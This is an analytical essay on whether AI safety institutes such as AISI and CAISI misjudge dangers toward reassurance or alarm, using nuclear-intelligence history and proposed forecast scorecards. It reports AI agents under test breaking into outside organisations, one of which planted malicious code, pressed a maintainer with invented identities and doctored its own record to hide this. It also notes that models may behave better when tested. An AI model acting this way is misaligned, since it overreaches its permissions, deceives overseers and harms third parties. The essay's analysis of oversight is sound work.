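In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations when they were supposed to be taking cybersecurity tests. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google later confirmed that their own models had entered outside companies' systems during tests. One might have expected government AI institutes to foresee this, since their job is to find dangerous behaviour before the public encounters it.

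AISI came close to warning of the OpenAI and Hugging Face break-in. Its July post on cheating described a model given a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to reach AISI's testing systems. AISI thought the attempt could have succeeded against weaker defences, and warned that a single attack on surrounding infrastructure could do significant harm. But The Decoder's report on the post noted that the two companies had recently disclosed the break-in, so the post was hardly an advance warning.

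AISI's own incident began four days after the post. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise, on two ranges and with seven models. In ten runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

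GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 took the rest in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI also could not establish when the agents understood that their targets were real.

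OpenAI gave a milder account of its model's part. The model had put attack code on a server on the public internet, but OpenAI stressed that the setup did not work and that there was no evidence that any real system had contacted it. AISI still counted the model's actions as unauthorised, because the model used real outside accounts and the exercise did not require those actions.

As in the earlier cheating case, the agents had open access to the internet, and in some runs mistaken instructions led them to think they could not solve the exercise within the rules. AISI had strengthened its own systems after that case, and they held this time, but the changes did not protect people outside AISI. AISI admits that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with older models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real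 time. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour.

This was a familiar kind of miss, in which AISI had itself published a strategic warning that models would break the rules of a test but underestimated how far they would go. CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek dealt with a different danger, that an outsider would take control of an agent. They gave no particular reason to expect an agent to attack strangers to finish an exercise.

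AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI was ready to resume most of its evaluations by 1 October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. For GPT-6 Astra, it used a simulation in which no action could reach the real world. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI ran this test before the model's public release, so it did look for the danger in advance, but only after the events of the summer had made that danger widely known.

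### Nine judgements that can be scored

Only nine of these judgements have an outcome or an outside check that allows even a rough score.

| Judgement | Later evidence | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025: the length of hacking tasks doubles every eight months | AISI's next estimate was 4.7 months | Toward reassurance |
| AISI, February 2026: it doubles every 4.7 months | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded the trend | Toward reassurance |
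| AISI, April 2026: Mythos Preview is a step up | Epoch AI agreed about exploiting flaws | None |
| AISI, spring 2026: GPT-5.5 is about level with Mythos Preview | Epoch AI found this true only of an early version | Toward reassurance about the released Mythos Preview |
| AISI, before July 2026: internet access during tests is an acceptable risk | Agents targeted real people | Toward reassurance |
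| AISI, 2026: leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind on hacking | Epoch AI estimated six to seven | None |
| AISI, 2026: Zero Energy will hold for a long time | Models solved it the first time AISI tested them | Toward reassurance |
| CAISI, autumn 2025: DeepSeek performs less well than American models | AISI found a similar lag in open-weight models' hacking ability | None |
| CAISI, November 2025: Kimi K2 Thinking is the most capable Chinese model | Artificial Analysis ranked it second in the world | None |

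All five errors were toward reassurance. If they were independent and each was equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16. But three of them, the two doubling times and the hopes for Zero Energy, reflect the same surprise, the speed of progress in hacking. Counting those three as one error leaves three in total, which would agree by chance one time in four. None of the nine judgements came with a probability, so nobody can calculate how far they leaned toward reassurance in percentage points.

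The score also depends on AISI's willingness to disclose its mistakes. The public learned of its internal February estimate, the judgement about internet access and the hopes for Zero Energy only when AISI reported that they had been wrong. CAISI has no errors in the table, but it has only two entries, both easy comparisons between existing models.

Developers have also made reassuring errors. In November 2026, METR reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in August and found that the report understated how much the company's AI research was accelerating. The institutes get part of their information from these companies, so they could repeat a developer's underestimate.

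False alarms would be harder to detect in this record than underestimates, which are plain within weeks when a model beats a trend line. AISI said that Mythos Preview can attack a weakly defended network, which would remain true even if no criminal used it that way, and AISI has not said how many such attacks to expect. The uneventful release of GPT-5.5 counted against people who had predicted a catastrophe, but AISI had not predicted one.

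## Which way should AI institutes be expected to err?

The intelligence record can support very different forecasts of how an AI institute will err, depending on which past cases the forecaster uses. If past errors are a guide to the next one, then:

**chance that the next error is a miss = past misses ÷ (past misses + past false alarms)**

The table applies this to Bollfrass's ratio, published by Good Authority, and to two sets of estimates from Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*.

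| Past judgements | Misses to false alarms | Chance that the next error is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| How far nuclear programmes had got, since the 1960s | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Whether countries wanted nuclear weapons, 1957–58 | 4 to 18 | 18% |
| Whether countries wanted nuclear weapons, 1960–66 | 13 to 8 | 62% |

The AI institutes' own short record suggests that they will miss threats more often than they raise false alarms. All five errors found so far were reassuring, or all three if related surprises count once. Laplace's rule of succession allows for a short record by adding one imaginary error in each direction. This turns three out of three into four out of five, an 80 per cent chance that the next error will be a miss. That estimate is probably too high, because false alarms about AI are harder to expose than misses.

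### Why none of these figures fits

Bollfrass's ratio describes states that were hiding weapons programmes, whereas AI developers compete to show what their products can do. The analysts of 1957 and 1958 judged the political intentions of foreign governments, many of them friendly, and had little political reporting to go on. The 1960s analysts had learned from early mistakes, as an institute that tests models every month might. But they made only 21 errors, so the true share of errors that were misses could plausibly be between about 41 and 79 per cent.

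The share of errors that are misses also depends on how many of the dangers are real. In the 1960s the analysts missed about 23 per cent of the real cases and raised false alarms in 8 per cent of the harmless ones. Suppose an institute has the same error rates and judges 100 possible dangers. If ten are real, it should expect about two misses and seven false alarms, so 24 per cent of its errors will be misses. If 50 are real, it should expect about twelve misses and four false alarms, and the share rises to 74 per cent. Two people who agree about an institute's competence can therefore disagree about whether it will mostly miss dangers or mostly raise false alarms, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

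*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, offers a comparison from outside intelligence: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The report argues that the panel's need for consensus exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates, and that the panel understated the pace of change. It predicts similar pressure on any such body for AI. But it measures the understatement against the upper range of climate projections, which is weaker evidence of a bias toward understatement than a comparison with the central projections would be.

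A better forecast would be based on the conditions that made past threat assessments too low or too high, and on which of those conditions an AI institute faces.

### Whether a danger exists, or when it will arrive

American agencies predicted that more states would acquire nuclear weapons than did, but often underestimated how far an existing programme had advanced. By analogy, an AI institute is likely to expect new AI abilities later than they arrive, and to overstate the chance that a known ability will lead to serious harm.

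AISI's record supports the prediction about timing, since it twice underestimated how fast hacking ability was growing. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reports another judgement about timing from June 2026, when the intelligence agencies of the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI models capable of wreaking havoc in cyberspace were "months away" from being publicly available. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI has measured, a closed model released that June should have an open-weight match between October 2026 and January 2027. But "months away" could also cover the following spring, so the warning is hard to prove wrong.

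The prediction about harm is less certain. The agencies overestimated the number of nuclear states partly because most governments that could have built a bomb chose not to. An AI model may have millions of users, and it can cause harm if only a few of them choose to misuse it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has said that the country should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. According to The Straits Times, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. He also said there was evidence that AI had assisted one that forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline.

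### What ministers believe

Latham found that American estimates of Soviet weapons, especially forecasts, drifted toward what the president already believed. An institute that behaved this way would become more alarmist under a worried government and more reassuring under a confident one.

In September 2026 more than 70 British lawmakers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). About ten weeks later, de Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham a letter about the limits of current safety methods, which he used to tell a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. AISI's directors were not just repeating the government's public position, though Burnham may already have been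 growing more worried in private.

The incentives have since changed. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) commits Burnham to the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, and he wants the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI in 2027. Rovner argued that leaders put pressure on intelligence agencies when they need help persuading others. On that theory, we should expect AISI to lean toward alarm in its judgements about human control until the G20 summit, even if nobody asks it to.

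In the United States, the pressure is probably to reassure people about American models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a report that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) about these restrictions dates the order, on AI innovation and security, to 2 June. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

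Deference should also make CAISI more alarmist about Chinese models, but the evidence is mixed. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the commerce secretary that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. A government that wanted alarm about China had good reason to keep publishing them. Khanna also pointed out that one head of CAISI had lost the job after four days and the next had resigned after three months. With that much turnover, staff may struggle to tell what their superiors want to hear.

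### How soon the truth comes out

In Latham's model, a director has the most reason to slant a report when nobody can check it soon. Outsiders can test a released AI model within days, so an institute has little to gain by telling ministers what they want to hear about the model's abilities. We should therefore expect errors about current abilities to be small and short-lived. Errors about distant dangers could be large, and we should expect them to follow the beliefs of whoever is in office.

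The sentence that Burnham quoted from AISI's letter belongs to the second kind. According to it, AISI's directors believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. It gives no date or probability, so Miller would have had to leave it out of his count as too vague to score, as he did with about a fifth of the old nuclear judgements.

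The directors may have had good reason to avoid a precise probability, which could have suggested knowledge they did not have. But if AI remains under control for ten years, some people will call the letter a false alarm, others will say it prompted the precautions that worked, and the letter's wording will be too imprecise to settle who is right.

### The most recent public failure

The most visible recent failure was the series of break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026. CNAS (2026), a Washington research organisation, called the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot and urged the government to expand CAISI's capacity to evaluate new risks. If institutes overcorrect for a miss, as Tetlock and Mellers suspect intelligence agencies do, we should expect them to raise too many alarms about agents escaping from tests over the next year or so. They might also neglect other dangers, as General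 Short did when he guarded his aircraft against saboteurs.

An earlier surprise offers a small test of whether institutes overcorrect. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* describes how two DeepSeek models surprised the world in December 2024 and January 2025. An overcorrecting institute would have overrated DeepSeek's next models. CAISI instead judged in autumn 2025 that they lagged behind American ones, and outside evidence broadly supported this. This counts slightly against overcorrection, but CAISI had not made the original mistake itself, and the commerce secretary was pleased with its reassuring answer.

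### What an alert costs the companies

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. That goodwill looked uncertain in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get access to new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

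AISI's access to American models also depends on the US government. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that in October the White House reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. By November, AISI was testing an unreleased OpenAI model again. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder.

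The risk of losing access raises the alert threshold. If A is the expected harm from access lost because of an alert, then:

**alert threshold = (C + A) ÷ L**

In the earlier example, an alert cost 2 (C) and prevented a loss of 100 (L), so the threshold was 2 per cent. If an alert also has a 1-in-20 chance of making a developer withdraw its models, and the institute would have used its access to prevent later losses of 60, then A is 3 and the threshold rises to 5 per cent. An institute that estimates a 4 per cent risk will stay quiet, even though its estimate may be accurate and the public would have wanted the alert.

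Losing access can also distort the estimate itself. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, an institute that relies on a three-month-old test will understate current ability by about a third, unless it adjusts for that growth.

However, companies sometimes benefit from warnings. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, thinks people should take a warning from Anthropic seriously but should not let it be used as an excuse to entrench American laboratories. A general warning about AI can make a developer look responsible, and a warning about a Chinese open-weight model may bring it customers. An institute that depends on American developers can therefore be expected to say too little about the dangers of particular American products, but it has no such reason to play down the dangers of AI in general or of Chinese models.

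### How testing AI differs from spying on states

No hostile state is hiding the models that AISI tests, and the institute can examine an open-weight model directly. This removes one of the main reasons intelligence agencies underestimated nuclear programmes. But developers hold much of the evidence about closed models, including unreleased ones. CNAS warns that policymakers and the public may be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg".

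Bollfrass's findings suggest that access might help. Intelligence estimates tended to be better when the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections were stricter. Even inspectors who only checked the accounts of declared sites made secret work much harder to hide. He also found that analysts learned a lot from which restrictions governments refused to accept. An institute could similarly learn from developers' refusals, for instance when a company will not promise to report accidents with its internal models.

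Companies may prefer to share safety information with someone other than their government. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* wanted an independent body to collect it. They cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

A model may behave better when it is being tested, whereas a tank looks the same whether or not a satellite is photographing it. More testing of the same kind won't remove this bias toward judging models safe.

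Outside experts can correct an institute's mistakes if it publishes its results, but governments can stop publication, as American officials reportedly did in June. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August and still had not released it in September.

Institutes can also learn quickly because they can measure the same ability again within months, as AISI did when it revised its estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking. The nuclear analysts had to wait years to find out whether they were right, yet they improved from 56 per cent correct in 1958 to 92 per cent in 1960. An institute should do at least as well on current abilities, but it cannot get the same practice at forecasting a catastrophe that has never happened.

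### Writers who compare AI with past warnings

Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator before 11 September, and R. P. Eddy wrote *Warnings* (2017) about modern Cassandras, people whose correct warnings others ignore. In an article about the book, they compared fears about AI with the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers had predicted. They asked whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligence will probably destroy humanity, might be another Cassandra.

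This comparison has the same weakness as the list of famous intelligence failures, because Challenger is a case in which the warning was right. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) complains that only small parts of *Warnings* explain how to tell valuable warnings from those that should be ignored. The reviewer thought Clarke and Eddy chose their cases better than most people would, but was not convinced that they had explained how to do so.

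In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency likens the break-ins of 2026 to the signs that officials failed to put together before 11 September. OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The article proposes a weekly council of officials and developers, which would ask for the most dangerous plausible explanation of the latest signs and report to one senior official in the White House. Having one body see all the signs might have helped Israel in October 2023. But Friedman found that people tend to agree with whatever statement is put to them, so a council that asks for the most dangerous explanation every week may come to believe it. The council would also ask for the evidence on both sides, which partly guards against this.

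Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply the method that Grabo and her colleagues used to watch for wars. They list seven indicators that people may be losing control of an AI system:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- pursuit of goals that its designers did not intend
- gradual drift in its behaviour

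They find that all seven indicators have already appeared somewhere, so an indicator's presence alone no longer distinguishes a dangerous month from an ordinary one. They try to solve this with warning levels from 0 to 5, based on how widespread and harmful the behaviour is. But the levels can be hard to apply. An analyst could rate the agent's attempt to plant malicious code during AISI's July tests at level 1 because it began in a controlled evaluation, or at level 4 because it combined several indicators with deliberate concealment.

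*From benchmark to threat model using capability trajectories* compares the belief that AI progress will stay gradual and visible with the belief, before 11 September, that terrorists could not organise a sophisticated surprise attack on the United States. AISI's experience partly supports the comparison. Progress in hacking was faster than the trend, though it was visible.

Few writers reject the comparison with intelligence warning outright, but some reject the forecasting it depends on. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that AI is hard to predict because experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude and new abilities can emerge abruptly. It criticises governments for trying to predict threats before acting, and favours monitoring events and adapting, as Dutch flood planners do. Governments would build capabilities useful in many different crises, without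 first having to rank the risks.

This is good advice for dangers that nobody can estimate, and it would have helped the Israeli army in 1973, which had counted on being warned. But a government that monitors and adapts must still decide which signs should trigger a response, and how much to spend on preparation given how likely it thinks the crises are. An institute that leans toward reassurance would trigger the response too late.

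### Conditional forecasts

The forecasts in the table below start from even odds between a miss and a false alarm. The odds of a miss double when the question is about when an ability will arrive, because the evidence for that condition includes both the nuclear record and AISI's own errors. Every other condition multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5, because the evidence for it comes almost entirely from outside AI. The condition about leaders' beliefs applies only when nobody can check the answer within a year. These multipliers are guesses, and readers who trust one condition more than another can change them.

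| What the institute is judging | Conditions applied | Chance that an error would be a miss |
|---|---|---|
| When models will reach a measurable ability | Question about timing (× 2) | 67% |
| Whether an unreleased American model is safe to release | An alert is costly to the developer (× 1.5) | 60% |
| Whether a Chinese open-weight model endangers its users | An alert suits American developers (÷ 1.5) | 40% |
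| Whether agents will attack outsiders in the next year | Break-ins of summer 2026 (÷ 1.5) | 40% |
| AISI: whether a known ability will cause a disaster within five years | Question about whether harm will occur (÷ 1.5); worried prime minister (÷ 1.5) | 31% |
| CAISI: whether a known ability of American models will cause a disaster within five years | Question about whether harm will occur (÷ 1.5); White House inclined to reassurance (× 1.5) | 50% |

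These percentages give the likely direction of an error, not the chance of making one. They are much closer to 50 per cent than the 91 and 18 per cent from the nuclear counts because the evidence for any single condition is too weak to justify such confidence.

New events should change these forecasts. If Parliament gave AISI the power to demand access to models, the forecast for unreleased American models should move toward 50 per cent. If developers withheld their models for several months, the chance that AISI would predict new abilities too late should rise above 67 per cent. A disaster that no institute had foreseen should make false alarms about similar dangers more likely.

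### A scorecard for an institute

Nobody can tell from one outcome whether a forecast was sound. Friedman gives the example of a general who says there is a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and then loses, perhaps through bad judgement and perhaps through bad luck. The usual remedy is to score many forecasts together. An institute could start with entries like these, in which the probabilities and thresholds are invented:

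| Harmful event | Forecast made | Closes | Resolution rule | Probability | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download a model that can take over a small company network | 1 January 2027 | 30 June 2027 | An open-weight model finishes The Last Ones in at least three of ten attempts | 60% | 30% |
| An agent under test breaks into an outside organisation | 1 January 2027 | 31 December 2027 | The developer or the organisation confirms the break-in | 40% | 5% |
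| An AI-assisted attack stops an essential public service | 1 January 2027 | 31 December 2028 | The National Cyber Security Centre attributes to AI-assisted attackers an outage of at least 24 hours | 20% | 2% |

Every entry describes something harmful, so too high a probability always means too much alarm. The institute would write the resolution rule in advance, and an outsider would apply it. If the institute repeats a forecast without new evidence, the scorer should count it once.

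Recording the alert threshold makes it possible to tell wrong beliefs from a justified readiness to warn. All three probabilities are above their thresholds, so the institute would issue three alerts. Suppose that only the first event happens. The scorecard then shows one correct warning, two false alarms and no misses. The lean is only about +7 percentage points, because the mean forecast was 40 per cent and a third of the events happened, even though two false alarms out of three alerts looks alarmist. Misses and false alarms need separate columns because a single error rate could hide a fall in one that came with a rise in the other.

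The scorecard should also include the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. For the countries that American agencies singled out as intelligence targets in 1958, the 1957 and 1958 forecasts scored 0.520. An analyst who used the average frequency for that period as the probability for every statement would have scored 0.243. From 1960 to 1966 the agencies scored 0.065, against 0.230 for the same simple method. An institute that kept such a record would know within a year or two whether its experts were doing better than a fixed guess.

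Ikani advises grading a warning's analysis and its political reception separately, which suggests adding a column for what ministers did with the forecast. If they acted on an alert and the harm did not occur, the scorer should mark the harm as possibly prevented, and calculate the results with and without such cases. Some forecasts would be too sensitive to publish, but the institute could give them to an outside auditor on the day it made them and publish only the totals.

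A scorecard needs many forecasts to show bias. With 100 independent forecasts of 20 per cent each, an unbiased institute's lean would usually fall within eight points of zero, so a lean of 15 points would be clear evidence of bias. If the scorecard counted only the direction of errors, an institute that was right 87 per cent of the time, like the nuclear analysts of the 1960s, would need about 400 judgements before anyone could reliably distinguish twice as many misses as false alarms from equal numbers of each.
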